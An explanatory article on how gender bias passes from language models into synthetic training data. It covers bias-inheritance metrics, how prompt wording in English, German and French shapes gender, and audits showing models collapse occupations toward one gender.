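# Gender bias transmitted through synthetic training data written by language models

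## What synthetic training data is and how gender bias in it is measured

Synthetic training data is text that a language model writes and developers use to train a language model. A language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next word from the words before it. The model that writes the text is the generator, and the model that learns from it is the downstream model; the two may be the same model at different stages. Much synthetic text is code or mathematics, but some includes people, such as characters in stories, customers in sample conversations or parties to an invented lawsuit. Because English has gendered pronouns, the generator usually gives these people a gender, sometimes based on a gender or first name in the prompt and sometimes without any such cue. If those choices follow a stereotype, or if the generator attaches different traits and careers to women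 and men, the downstream model may learn the stereotype.

In 2016 Bolukbasi and colleagues documented links between gender and occupation in word embeddings, the lists of numbers that programs use to represent words. In *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) measured how such links affect software that reads real biographies. Research on machine-written training text gathered pace in 2023, when Shumailov and colleagues described model collapse, in which models trained repeatedly on the output of earlier models drift away from the original human text and lose its rarer cases. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found in 2024 that mixing human text back in reduces the problem. In *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued that research on machine-written training text had largely overlooked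 social bias, and set out to measure it.

### From a prompt to a trained model

*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), a report by the American chip maker NVIDIA on a model with 550 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), describes a current example of synthetic training data. Part of the model's training data teaches it how to respond to unsafe requests. NVIDIA's researchers collected prompts from several sources and matched each with a response policy, a rule for what a good answer does. For each prompt, a language model then wrote some reasoning about the safety guidelines and an answer that follows the policy. This produced about 45,000 English examples, originally assembled for an earlier model. A translation model translated them into German, Spanish, French, Japanese, Italian and Chinese. The researchers had each translation translated back into English and discarded examples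 that scored below 0.8 for similarity to the original, which removed 10 to 15 per cent of each language. They also read some of the best- and worst-scoring translations, drew a balanced sample across the languages, and ended with about 135,000 examples.

These examples went into supervised fine-tuning, in which a model already trained on a huge general corpus is trained further on prompts paired with good answers. The next stage was reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers and training rewards the better ones. NVIDIA released the finished model along with training data, so other developers can build on either.

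A filter catches what its designers thought to test for. NVIDIA's similarity score detects bad translations, but it would pass accurate translations in which every nurse is a woman. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, did filter for one trait of its generators. Before training the larger of its two reasoning models, it removed answers that carried the identity of another model. A generator's traits evidently do pass into its text. This one is easy to search for, but a tendency to make surgeons male shows up only when someone counts the male and female surgeons.

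Gender passes from the text into the downstream model by the same route as grammar or facts. *Towards Resource-Efficient LLMs* (2026), a study of the energy that such training consumes, gives the standard objective. For a prompt $x$ and a generated answer $y$ of $s$ words or word-pieces, training adjusts the parameters $\theta$ of the downstream model to reduce

$$L(\theta; x, y) = -\sum_{t=1}^{s} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

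The formula penalizes the model at each position $t$ for giving a low probability to the word the generator wrote there. If the prompt asks for a biography of a nurse and the second sentence of the answer begins with "She", the penalty shrinks when the model makes "she" more likely at that point. The formula applies the same penalty whether the word reflects a fact worth learning or just a tendency of the generator.

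Developers accept this risk because the method is cheap and works. The generator writes a dataset once, and models of many sizes can then train on it. Li and colleagues also point to a shortage of good human text, which is hard to collect and filter. The gains can be large. When NVIDIA added synthetic questions and answers to a late stage of training, the score on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, rose from 30.8 to 41.9, though average mathematics scores hardly changed.

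By 2025 and 2026, training on synthetic data had become ordinary among developers who publish their recipes. *Olmo 3* lists about 2.27 million prompts for fine-tuning its smaller reasoning model, and the team used language models to write reasoning for the answers. *It's All Training* (2026) describes small models trained only on synthetic text. Two models of the same size, trained on Wikipedia and on educational documents, trailed them by 11 to 17 points even after extra training on conversations. Companies also train on text generated by other companies' models. *EngGPT2* (2026) used a dataset that NVIDIA had published and that Qwen3 and DeepSeek models had written, so those models' tendencies could reach EngGPT2 even though its developers never prompted them. The dataset is mostly code, mathematics and general questions, and it is unclear how much gendered content it contains. *FineInstructions*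 (2026) warns that synthetic data may amplify the generator's biases, and responds by copying near-exact excerpts from human documents wherever possible.

### Bias inheritance and the bias ratio

Li and colleagues gave the danger a name and a notation. Bias inheritance is the passing on, and possible growth, of bias when a model trains on generated text. Let $D_0$ be the original human-written dataset and $D_a$ the text that a model $f$ generates. Fine-tuning $f$ on the two together yields a new model $f^*$. The bias ratio is the generated share of the combined set:

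$$\gamma = \frac{|D_a|}{|D_0 \cup D_a|}.$$

Researchers study bias inheritance by varying $\gamma$ and observing how $f^*$ behaves. Li and colleagues used values of 0, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent. Their main gender experiments had 3,600 training examples, so the lowest ratio above zero meant 180 generated biographies and the highest 1,800. Because the total was fixed, each generated biography replaced a human-written one.

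The name "bias ratio" can mislead because $\gamma$ measures the share of generated texts in the training data, not how biased they are. A balanced set of generated texts and a stereotyped one can both have a $\gamma$ of 50 per cent. The definition also combines the claim that bias is passed on with the claim that it grows, and these need different evidence. In most of these experiments the model trains on its own output, so it already had whatever bias the text contains, and finding that bias after fine-tuning proves little. The informative comparison is with the same model fine-tuned on human text alone, at $\gamma = 0$. A claim of growth requires a bias larger than the one the model had before fine-tuning.

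### Representation and treatment

A dataset can represent women and men unequally in its composition (how many of its nurses or architects are women, men or neither) and in its description (how the text describes a person of a given gender and occupation). Unequal treatment occurs when the downstream model handles people differently by gender, such as in whom it recommends for a job, what salary it proposes or whose occupation it recognises.

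Li and colleagues test all three kinds of treatment. For hiring, they give the model eight names, a woman's and a man's from each of four cultural groups, say that all the candidates have similar qualifications, and ask it to choose one. They repeat this 60 times for each profession. A model with no gender preference would pick women about half the time. For salaries, they show the model 60 real biographies per profession, half of them women's, and average the salaries it proposes. The salary test is weaker on its own, because the women and men have had different careers, which might explain a difference in average pay. It is better evidence if the gap widens after fine-tuning when the model is shown the same biographies.

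How often women and men appear in synthetic data is not a simple predictor of how a model trained on that data treats them. In Li and colleagues' study, the generator wrote about more women than men in most professions, but the main downstream model was still worse at recognising women's occupations.

### Three yardsticks for a gender share

Unlike treatment, where equally qualified people should get equal offers, composition has no obvious standard. Suppose a generator writes 1,000 biographies of nurses from a prompt that doesn't mention gender, and 910 of them are about women. Whether that share is biased depends on what it is compared with.

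The output has 410 more women than it would if the numbers of women and men were equal, but its share of women almost exactly matches that in human-written biographies. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin, 2026) reports a gender imbalance of 0.816 for nurses in its sample of human-written biographies from *Bias in Bios*, where 0 means equal numbers and 1 means a single gender. Women are the majority, so their share is (1 + 0.816) / 2, or about 91 per cent.

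Labour-force statistics provide a third benchmark, which varies with country, year and how narrowly occupations are defined. If women made up 85 per cent of nurses in a national table (an invented figure), the generator would overshoot by six percentage points. The overshoot would look much larger against a table with broader categories. For example, 2024 figures from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics imply that women held about 57 per cent of jobs in "professional and related occupations", a group that includes nursing, engineering and law. A comparison with the workforce therefore needs women's share of the specific occupation.

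Each baseline suits a different purpose. Equal numbers suit the goal that a model should not learn to expect a woman whenever it reads "nurse". Labour statistics can be used to check whether the text is accurate about the world. For bias inheritance, the most direct comparison is with the human-written data that the generated text replaces, because it isolates the effect of the switch. But that baseline depends on the experiment. Li and colleagues drew equal numbers of women and men from *Bias in Bios* for every profession, so 91 per cent women would be a large departure from the data replaced, even though it matches the full collection. Human biographies can also differ from the workforce, and De-Arteaga and colleagues note that people with biographies online are not representative of all workers.

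The measured share of women depends on whether the count includes texts that give no gender. If 40 of 100 biographies use "she", 20 use "he" and 40 use neither, women make up 40 per cent of all the people and 67 per cent of those with a stated gender. The choice can therefore change whether women appear underrepresented or overrepresented relative to an even split.

### *Bias in Bios* and the equal-opportunity gap

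*Bias in Bios* contains 397,340 English biographies in 28 occupations, from 118,400 professors down to 1,406 rappers. De-Arteaga and colleagues collected them from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, by searching for lines that begin with a name and then state an occupation. They inferred each person's gender from the pronouns. In the test, a program predicts the person's occupation from the biography without its opening sentence, which states the occupation.

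The equal-opportunity gap compares how often the program succeeds for men and for women. For gender $g$ and occupation $y$, the true positive rate is the share of people with that gender and occupation whom the program assigns to the right occupation:

$$\mathrm{TPR}_{g,y} = P(\hat{Y} = y \mid G = g,\, Y = y),$$

where $Y$ is the true occupation, $\hat{Y}$ the predicted one and $G$ the person's gender. Proskurina and colleagues subtract the women's rate from the men's. If a model recognises nurses in 90 per cent of women's biographies and 80 per cent of men's, the gap is −10 percentage points. De-Arteaga and colleagues subtract the other way round and would write +10, so a gap means little until its author states the order.

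Overall accuracy can hide such a gap. Given 910 biographies of women nurses and 90 of men, a model with those rates would recognise 819 women and 72 men, an accuracy of 89 per cent. Men would be 9 per cent of the nurses but only 8.1 per cent of those recognised. De-Arteaga and colleagues proved that the minority gender's share of an occupation always shrinks in this way when its recognition rate is lower, and they found the same effect in practice. Women were 14.6 per cent of the surgeons in their test data. One of their classifiers recognised 71 per cent of the men and 54.5 per cent of the women, so a recruiter who relied on it would see a group of surgeons that was only 11.6 per cent women.

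Gaps in opposite directions cancel when averaged across occupations, so Proskurina and colleagues square each gap, average the squares and take the square root. In the invented example, with gaps of −10 points for nurses and +16.5 for surgeons, the plain average is 3.25 points and theirs is about 13.6. Scores from different studies are still hard to compare, because the number of choices varies. De-Arteaga and colleagues' classifiers chose among 28 occupations, whereas Proskurina and colleagues offer the model only two, such as nurse and physician. A gap can also narrow because the model has become worse at recognising the group it used to favour.

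A gap also doesn't prove that the model reacts to gender itself, since women's and men's biographies differ in content. To check this, De-Arteaga and colleagues removed first names, swapped male and female pronouns and titles, and left the rest unchanged. Between 4.6 and 12.2 per cent of predictions changed, depending on the classifier. They also deleted these markers and had a program guess the person's gender from the remaining text, using equal numbers of women and men in each occupation. It guessed correctly up to 68.2 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for chance, helped by words such as "husband" and "women". Li and colleagues call their human-written training data unbiased, but although their sample is balanced in composition, its descriptions very probably still contain clues to gender.

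Nearly all the studies in this field count only women and men, largely because their materials do. The labels in *Bias in Bios* are based on "he" and "she", the names in Li and colleagues' hiring test come from lists of male and female names, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics divides all 161.3 million employed Americans into 85.3 million men and 76.0 million women. None of these sources has a figure for checking whether a generator writes about too few non-binary people, and a generator that never wrote about them could get a perfect score on every measure described above. De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge that a binary label erases people who do not fit it, and Li and colleagues list it among their study's limitations.

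## How a prompt states, hints at or leaves out gender

The wording of prompts partly determines whether a synthetic dataset contains more women or more men. A request for a biography of a nurse leaves the nurse's gender to the generator, while a request for a female nurse states it, and a first name such as Fatima strongly hints at it. Li and colleagues based their gender experiments on these differences, using seven prompt templates that each produced a separate body of training text.

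### Seven prompts for one occupation

The simplest template asks for a 100-word biography of someone in a given profession. It is a neutral prompt, with no gender word, no name and no instruction to balance the genders. The other six come from crossing two choices. The prompt either describes one person or presents two colleagues and asks for a biography of the outstanding one. It also identifies people by gender alone, by gender together with age and culture, or by first name. For a nurse, the requests look like this:

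| Kind of prompt | Label in the study by Li and colleagues | Request |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Neutral | A biography of a nurse |
| Stated-gender | Contextual single explicit | A biography of a female nurse |
| Stated-gender, with age and culture | Contextual intersectional explicit | A biography of a 40-year-old female nurse influenced by Portuguese culture |
| Name-cued | Contextual implicit | A biography of a person named Fatima |
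| Comparison, by gender | Contrastive single explicit | A woman and a man work as nurses in one hospital: a biography of whichever is outstanding |
| Comparison, by gender, age and culture | Contrastive intersectional explicit | The same, for a 30-year-old woman influenced by Arabic culture and a 50-year-old man influenced by Chinese culture |
| Comparison, by name | Contrastive implicit | The same, for Fatima and Wei |

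In these labels, "explicit" means that the prompt states the person's gender, not that the resulting text is openly prejudiced. A fair and unremarkable account of a woman's career in dentistry counts as "explicit bias" data if the prompt specified a female dentist. Li and colleagues likewise call the output of all six templates biased because of how they produced it, without first measuring how stereotyped each text was.

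The name-cued template has no slot for a profession, and the paper's example of a name-cued prompt, about a person named João, mentions none. The published template with age and culture also lacks this slot, but that may be a slip, since the paper gives a filled-in example about a male professor. Each biography goes into a training question whose correct answer is the person's profession. If the researchers ran the name-cued prompt in its published form, the generator had to make up an occupation, and some biographies may have been paired with the wrong answer in training. This makes the study's results for name-cued prompts harder to interpret.

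Li and colleagues treat every name as a cue to several identities at once. They have three kinds of cue rather than four because no name signals gender alone. Their lists contain ten women's and ten men's names for each of four cultures. A difference between biographies of Fatima and Wei could come from gender or culture, whereas comparing Fatima with Omar, both from the Arabic lists, better isolates gender.

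Even then, a name is only a probable cue. Carlos, José, Miguel and Pedro are on both the Portuguese and the Spanish lists of men's names, so they are weak evidence of which culture is meant. "Juan" is on the lists of Chinese women's names and Spanish men's names. If a prompt gives no other context, a model can reasonably guess that "Juan" is a Spanish man, but a researcher who drew the name from the Chinese list would record an error.

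### Composition and description

Every generated biography pairs a gender with a text, and a short piece of probability separates the two. Write $o$ for the occupation in the prompt, $g$ for the gender of the person in the finished biography and $x$ for the text. By the definition of conditional probability,

$$P(g, x \mid o) = P(g \mid o)\, P(x \mid g, o).$$

The share of nurse biographies that are about women described as caring is the product of two factors. The first is composition, the share of the nurses who are women, and the second is description, the share of those women who are described as caring. If 80 per cent of a generator's nurses are women and 30 per cent of those women are described as caring (both figures invented), then 0.8 × 0.3, or 24 per cent, of all its nurse biographies are about women described as caring.

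The equation applies whether or not the model selects a gender before writing the text. The gender may not appear until the first pronoun, but anyone can still sort the finished biographies by gender, count each group and compare their contents.

A neutral prompt leaves both the number of women and men and how they are described to the generator. When a prompt states gender, the developer sets the numbers, for instance by requesting 300 female nurses and 300 male ones, and any remaining difference between the women and the men is in how they are described. A comparison prompt may mention a woman and a man but leave the generator to select which of them is outstanding, so the generator still controls the gender composition of the outstanding group. That selection could also depend on who comes first in the sentence. A researcher would need to use both orders equally often to separate a preference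 for men from a preference for the first person mentioned.

Language models don't always produce text that matches the gender stated in the prompt. For *Women do not have heart attacks!*, Ducel, Hiebel and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned seven models to write French clinical cases, which are short accounts of a patient's illness and treatment. The patient's gender matched the prompt in 87.9 per cent of cases when the prompt specified a woman and 87.5 per cent when it specified a man. One of the researchers checked 350 cases by hand and found that the software used to detect the patient's gender had made only 7 errors, so detection errors can't explain most of the mismatches.

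The mismatches nearly cancelled out, so averaging the two sets of prompts gives 49.2 per cent women and 48.6 per cent men, close to the equal numbers a developer might ask for. But the models overrode the stated gender more often for some illnesses than for others, so the numbers for a single illness can be uneven even when the total is even. Developers who rely on stated-gender prompts should count the women and men in the output separately for each occupation or illness.

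Prompts that state a gender are also an imperfect way to study description, because stating the gender may itself change the description. People rarely write "female software engineer" unless the engineer's gender is relevant, so a model that has learned from their writing may respond to the phrase with a story about overcoming barriers in a male field. The same model might not write such a story when it happens to make an engineer a woman after a neutral prompt. Strictly, then, both factors depend on the prompt as well as the occupation. Comparing the output of stated-gender prompts with neutral-prompt output sorted by gender would show how much this matters, though it takes a lot of text if the generator rarely writes about one of the genders.

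The two factors also respond differently when a developer mixes generated text with human text. If women are a share $w_0$ of the people in the human-written data and $w_a$ of those in the generated data, and $\gamma$ is the bias ratio, their share of the mixture is

$$w = (1 - \gamma)\, w_0 + \gamma\, w_a.$$

A hypothetical dataset contains 600 biographies of nurses, the number Li and colleagues used for each profession. Half the people in the human-written data are women, and a neutral prompt yields 80 per cent women. At a bias ratio of 50 per cent, the human-written half of the mixture contains 150 women and the generated half contains 240, for a total of 390, or 65 per cent. At a bias ratio of 5 per cent, the share would be only 51.5 per cent, because the shift is proportional to the bias ratio $\gamma$.

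The uneven numbers also mean that a downstream model would learn about women nurses mainly from the generator and about men nurses mainly from human writers. The generator wrote 240 of the 390 biographies of women (62 per cent) but only 60 of the 210 biographies of men (29 per cent). Any tendency of the generator, even one unrelated to gender, such as listing awards, would therefore appear more often in the women's biographies.

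The developer can fix the composition by generating text about 150 women and 150 men. Half the people in the mixture are then women, and half the text about each group is generated. This doesn't change what the generator writes about each group. Suppose it describes 30 per cent of female nurses and 10 per cent of male nurses as caring, while human writers describe 15 per cent of both that way. The table shows the result for the whole mixture, again with invented figures.

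| Generated half of the data | Women in the mixture | Women called caring | Men called caring | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 240 women, 60 men | 65% | 24.2% | 13.6% | 10.7 points |
| 150 women, 150 men | 50% | 22.5% | 12.5% | 10.0 points |

Equal numbers of women and men remove all of the imbalance in composition but less than a tenth of the difference in description. A developer who counts pronouns would find no imbalance, but the downstream model would still be trained on text that describes women as caring almost twice as often as men. A generator can also describe women and men in the same terms but make nearly all its surgeons men.

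### Whether any prompt is neutral

In English, a neutral prompt gives a roughly direct view of the first factor, since the developer has said nothing about gender. However, someone worth writing a biography about may differ from the typical member of the profession. Occupation words can also have several meanings. "Painter" covers both artists and decorators, and a generator's share of women may depend on which meaning it uses. Li and colleagues' comparison prompts put the painters in a studio, which suggests artists, but their neutral prompt has no such detail.

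Other languages make it harder to leave gender out. Every German noun has a grammatical gender, even those that can refer to anyone, such as *die Person* ("the person", feminine) and *der Mensch* ("the human being", masculine). In *Exploring Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gnadt, Thulke and colleagues (2025) tested whether the noun's gender affects the gender of the people that models invent. They wrote six German prompts that ask for a text about a fictional person, using one of these two nouns and mentioning no occupation or trait. They collected about 2,000 texts from each of eight models. The invented person's gender matched the noun's in 53 to 80 per cent of the texts, depending on the model.

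If each noun appeared in half the prompts, a model unaffected by the noun would have a match rate of 50 per cent, even if it strongly favoured one gender. GPT-4o mini had the highest rate, 80 per cent, and wrote about women 64 per cent of the time overall. On that assumption, it wrote about women about 94 per cent of the time after *Person* and 34 per cent after *Mensch*. A researcher who used only *Person* would conclude that the model strongly prefers women, while one who used only *Mensch* would conclude that it prefers men.

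Claude 3 Haiku had the lowest match rate, 53 per cent, but this is weaker evidence than it looks that the noun did not influence the model. The model wrote about women 93 per cent of the time, so its match rate could not have exceeded 57 per cent however much the noun influenced it.

Part of the match may be an artefact of the measurement. A German text that keeps referring to *die Person* will also use the feminine pronoun *sie*, whatever the person's gender, and one of Gnadt and colleagues' two classifiers counted gendered words. The other was a language model, and they accepted a gender only when both agreed. Their classifications were right for 95 per cent of the 240 texts they checked by hand. Errors at that rate could not produce a match rate of 80 per cent on their own, but they make the rates near 50 per cent hard to interpret.

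Occupations are harder still, because a literal German version of "a biography of an architect" has to use either *Architektin*, a woman architect, or *Architekt*, which can mean a male architect or an architect of any gender. When Gnadt and colleagues gave models occupational titles, mainly masculine ones, the models often described what makes a good member of the profession instead of inventing a person. Adding "fictional" to the prompt fixed this. Another set of prompts avoided gendered titles by using descriptions such as "a person who works on a construction site", but these still need a noun like *Person* or *Mensch*. When the researchers adapted an English test of stereotypes, they dropped 13 question templates because they had trouble avoiding gendered language in German.

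*Architekt* is ambiguous because it can be used as a masculine generic, a masculine form that supposedly includes everyone. French has these too, so *les étudiants* can mean male students or students in general. In *Man Made Language Models?*, Doyen and Todirascu (2026) measured how often six models use masculine generics when answering everyday questions in French. On average, 27.57 per cent of answers contained one when the prompt did not, compared with 78.55 per cent when it did.

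The jump overstates the influence of the prompt's wording. Prompts that contain masculine generics are by definition about people, but many of the others are not, and an answer that mentions nobody can't contain a masculine generic. Among answers that did mention people, about 69 to 76 per cent contained a masculine generic even when the prompt had none. Counting only nouns that refer to people gives a fairer comparison. Masculine generics made up 54 to 59 per cent of these nouns, depending on the model, when the prompt had none, and 77 to 80 per cent when it had some. Neutral nouns such as *personne* fell from 15–18 per cent to 5–9 per cent. The two sets of questions also differed in subject, so even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the wording, but the change is large and similar in all six models.

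Doyen and Todirascu found that masculine generics made up 61 and 65 per cent of the nouns for people in two collections of human-written French answers, slightly more than in the models' answers to comparable prompts. This matters because French and German speakers in experiments by Gygax and colleagues in 2008 tended to take masculine plurals as referring to men, even for occupations they associated with women. Doyen and Todirascu say that training on synthetic data is one way the use of masculine generics could spread, but they did not train a model to test this.

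Masculine generics also make it harder to count women and men in a dataset. A French text about *un infirmier* may describe a male nurse or any nurse, and software that records it as male will overstate the share of men if the writer meant any nurse. When a text is about a particular person, French makes gender hard to omit. In the study by Ducel and colleagues, only 0.3 per cent of the clinical cases written from prompts without a stated gender were neutral, since the word for "patient" is itself masculine or feminine. The example prompt in the study also uses the masculine form, asking for a case that fits a *profil patient* (patient profile). The researchers didn't test a version without that wording, so how much it contributed to the models' tendency to generate male patients is unknown.

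An English prompt can introduce gender through the human-written text it includes. Proskurina and colleagues generated biographies in two ways, and neither uses a gender-neutral prompt, although they never deliberately specify a gender. In the first, they gave the model the opening 30 tokens (words or word-pieces) of a human-written biography and had it write the rest. The opening often contains a pronoun. One of their examples begins "She received her BS degree in Nutrition", and the continuations from five successive rounds of training all keep to "she" or "her". The mix of genders in the generated biographies therefore comes largely from the human-written ones. On average, the model writes only about 52 per cent of each finished biography, and the rest is copied from the human-written original.

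In the second, the instruction asks for a single-paragraph biography of someone in a given profession, without using a gender word. But it follows three human-written example biographies from the same profession, which usually reveal the person's gender. If 91 per cent of the nurses in the pool are women, as in the full *Bias in Bios* collection, all three examples will be about women in roughly 75 per cent of the prompts for nurses (0.91 cubed). If the generator also writes about a woman, it may be following its own association between nursing and women, or it may be copying the gender of the examples. To tell these apart, a researcher would have to remove the examples or balance their genders.

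## What models write when the prompt leaves gender out

To audit a model with a neutral prompt, researchers send it the same request many times, count the women and men in its replies, and compare the shares with a benchmark. In *Generating the Modal Worker*, van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2026) did this for 41 occupations. Their prompt read "Generate a profile for:", followed by an occupation and the words "in the United States". They sent it to OpenAI's GPT-4, Google's Gemini 2.5, Mistral AI's Mistral-medium and DeepSeek's V3.1. Each reply had to include a name, age, gender, ethnicity, salary, motivations and biography.

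The researchers requested 10,000 profiles per occupation from each model, except DeepSeek, from which they requested 1,000. They report a total of over 1.5 million, but these numbers add up to about 1.27 million. Each request ran in a fresh context, so a model could not use its earlier profiles to balance later ones. The researchers left the temperature, a setting that controls randomness, at its default. They used the Bureau of Labor Statistics' 2023 figures as the benchmark.

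### One gender per occupation

Van der Linden and colleagues measured how varied the profiles were within each occupation in two ways. One was the share of the commoner gender. The other was Shannon entropy, a standard measure of variety. If a share $p$ of the profiles are women, the entropy is

$$H = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

It equals 1 when women and men are equally common and 0 when everyone has the same gender. A 70–30 split gives 0.88, a 90–10 split 0.47 and a 99–1 split 0.08.

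The real occupations averaged 0.66, about the value for an 83–17 split. The models averaged 0.45 (Gemini), 0.30 (GPT-4) and 0.15 (Mistral), with DeepSeek between GPT-4 and Mistral. In the median occupation, every profile from Mistral or DeepSeek had the same gender, as did 99 per cent of GPT-4's. Gemini varied more, but in 20 of the 41 occupations it gave over 90 per cent of its profiles the same gender. The researchers call this modal generation, after the mode, the most common value in a set of data.

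The pattern was complete enough to limit a comparison of salaries between generated women and men. The researchers had usable official pay figures for 25 occupations, but one model had written profiles of both genders in only 11 of them.

The gender that a model gave most workers in an occupation was usually the real majority. Models reversed the majority in 27 of the 164 combinations of model and occupation, and in 20 of those they made women the majority in a field where most workers are men. Women are 23 per cent of American chefs, yet all four models made most chefs women, with shares from 59 to 100 per cent. Gemini reversed the majority in ten occupations, more than any other model. It made 78 per cent of engineers and 85 per cent of software developers women, compared with 15 and 20 per cent in the workforce. Truck drivers, construction workers and electricians were even more often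 men than in reality.

### Shift and exaggeration

To describe the pattern across occupations, van der Linden and colleagues fitted a curve to each model's output. Let $b_i$ be women's share of the workforce in occupation $i$, and $m_i$ their share of the model's profiles. The curve is a logistic regression:

$$\ln\frac{m_i}{1-m_i} = \alpha + \beta\,(b_i - \tilde b),$$

where $\tilde b$ is women's share in the median occupation, about 36 per cent. The intercept $\alpha$ determines the share of women that the curve predicts for that median occupation. For GPT-4 it is −0.13, which converts to 47 per cent, nearly 11 points above the workforce. This is the overall shift. The slope $\beta$ determines how quickly the model's share of women rises from male occupations to female ones. If it rises faster than in the workforce, the model exaggerates the differences that already exist.

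A model can have either tendency without the other. Adding ten points to women's share of every occupation would shift the shares without exaggerating the differences between occupations. Changing women's share from 30 per cent to 10 in one occupation and from 70 per cent to 90 in another would exaggerate the difference but leave the average at 50.

Putting the published coefficients into the equation gives the following shares of women in the generated profiles.

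| Women in the workforce | GPT-4 | Gemini 2.5 | Mistral | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7% | 12% | 3% | 1% |
| 36% | 47% | 28% | 43% | 45% |
| 50% | 88% | 51% | 92% | 97% |
| 70% | 99% | 80% | over 99% | over 99% |

Gemini's curve is the flattest. The other three models go from writing almost no women to almost no men as women's share of the workforce rises from 20 to 70 per cent. Van der Linden and colleagues convert the slopes into deviations from parity, which on their scale are negligible for Gemini (0.05) and small for the others (0.17 to 0.19). Those labels understate how steep the curves are in the middle, where many occupations lie.

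The shifts also need careful interpretation. The researchers report that the four models together underrepresent women by 6.1 points at the median occupation, but three of the four overrepresent them (by 10.7, 9.1 and 6.9 points) and only Gemini underrepresents them (by 7.6). The figures for individual models are more reliable, but they can also mislead. Gemini's shift is negative despite all its women engineers and software developers. One likely reason is that the researchers used robust regression, which gives less weight to occupations far from the general pattern.

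Other audits have also found a shift towards women. In *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (2025), ten models wrote 7,950 stories each, and women typically made up between 65 and more than 80 per cent of the characters. Li and colleagues' neutral prompts produced more women than men in most professions. *More Women, Same Stereotypes* scores each model by subtracting men's share in the benchmark from their share of the model's characters, then averaging the differences with their plus and minus signs kept. The score can therefore detect a shift, but exaggeration in female occupations can cancel exaggeration in male ones.

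### When 70 per cent becomes 100 per cent

Suppose women make up 70 per cent of an occupation and a developer requests 1,000 biographies of people in it. A model that matched the workforce would write 700 biographies of women and 300 of men. A model that always chose the more common gender would write all 1,000 about women. Women's share would then be 30 points too high, but the absence of men would be the bigger problem.

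If 700 synthetic biographies continue with "she" and 300 with "he", the downstream model's average training penalty is lowest when it gives "she" a probability of 0.7. If all 1,000 continue with "she", the penalty keeps falling as that probability approaches 1. An occupation with 55 per cent women and one with 95 per cent would look the same in such data, so the downstream model could not learn the difference between them.

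The developer also has fewer ways to repair a dataset that contains no men. If the dataset had 700 women and 300 men, the developer could equalize the numbers by discarding 400 of the women's biographies. Without any men, the developer needs new prompts that state gender or new text from elsewhere. Adding human-written text lowers women's share, but every biography of a man would then be human-written, so the downstream model would not train on any of the generator's descriptions of men in that job.

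A total across occupations can hide bias within each one. Suppose two occupations are the same size, and women make up 70 per cent of the first and 30 per cent of the second. If the generator makes everyone in the first a woman and everyone in the second a man, women still make up half the dataset, as they do in the actual workforce.

### Other tasks, other directions

Van der Linden and colleagues' models leaned towards women in professional jobs and towards men in manual ones. Gnadt and colleagues' six German prompts about a fictional person left out the occupation, so the results show only each model's general lean. Four of the eight models wrote mostly about women (Claude 3 Haiku 93 per cent of the time, Meta's Llama 3.1 71 per cent, EuroLLM 70 per cent and GPT-4o mini 64 per cent). The other four wrote mostly about men. Women made up 38 per cent of the people in texts by a modified version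 of Llama 3.1, and 28 or 29 per cent in those by Mistral Nemo, Occiglot and Sauerkraut, a version of Nemo fine-tuned for German.

The grammatical gender of the German nouns affected these numbers, but it can't explain the differences between models, which all received the same prompts. Gnadt and colleagues also wrote 457 prompts that add a stereotyped detail, such as a hobby, a trait or a job on a construction site, without stating the person's gender. When a text made the person's gender clear, that gender matched the stereotype 58 to 68 per cent of the time, depending on the model. The models followed the stereotypes to some degree whether they usually wrote about women or about men.

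Personality can take the place of occupation as the main information in the prompt. For *The Personality Trap*, Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) gave five models 826 completed personality questionnaires, each with 24 yes-or-no questions, and asked for a description of the person behind each one. The reply had to include eight attributes, among them gender. The researchers repeated the exercise ten times with each model. The average results were:

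| Model | Women | Men | Non-binary people |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 91% | 9% | 0.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88% | 9% | 3% |
| GPT-4o | 26% | 45% | 29% |
| Llama 3.1 (70 billion parameters) | 22% | 78% | 0.02% |
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) | 0% | 100% | 0% |

There is no obviously right answer here. In an earlier study, GPT-4o filled in the questionnaires while playing the parts of 655 young women and 171 young men, so the group was 79 per cent women. A model could not be expected to recover that figure, because a personality profile reveals little about a person's gender. The clearest finding is how much the models differ when given identical input.

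A high share of non-binary people, such as GPT-4o's 29 per cent, is not necessarily a sign of inclusion. In a further test, Amidei and colleagues changed the answers to give every person the maximum score for psychoticism, a trait that psychologists associate with aggression and antisocial behaviour. The non-binary share rose from 29 to 89 per cent for GPT-4o and from 3 to 97 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers know of no literature linking high psychoticism with LGBTQ+ identity, and they warn that the models may be treating such identities as a disorder. A dataset of these profiles would include many non-binary people but connect them with antisocial traits.

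*When LLMs Imagine People* (2026), an audit of 10,000 profiles from each of 12 models, reports another kind of stereotyping. Most of the models placed non-binary people mainly in creative and design work, whereas GPT-5 mini placed 41 per cent of them in IT and software. These percentages are shares of the non-binary characters, not of all the characters in each job.

### Animals and patients

A model can easily avoid gender in an animal story, because English allows "it" for a bear. In *Neutrality Bites*, Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026) had six models continue a story of up to three sentences in which a talking animal says, "I must go to the river." The animal was a bear, bird, cat, dog, mouse, pig or rabbit, and the destination was the river, a farm, a kitchen or a store. The models wrote 50 stories for each combination of animal, place and sampling temperature, or 23,800 in all. The researchers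 used software to identify which pronouns referred to the animal, and checked its results against 200 stories they had labelled by hand.

The animal was female in 2.2 per cent of the stories and male in 40.6 per cent. The remaining 57.2 per cent used "it" or repeated the animal's name. "They" for a single animal appeared in only two stories. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 had the highest share of male animals (65.2 per cent), while Olmo 3 had the lowest (11.5 per cent) and left 85.3 per cent without a gender. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest share of female animals, at just 3.8 per cent.

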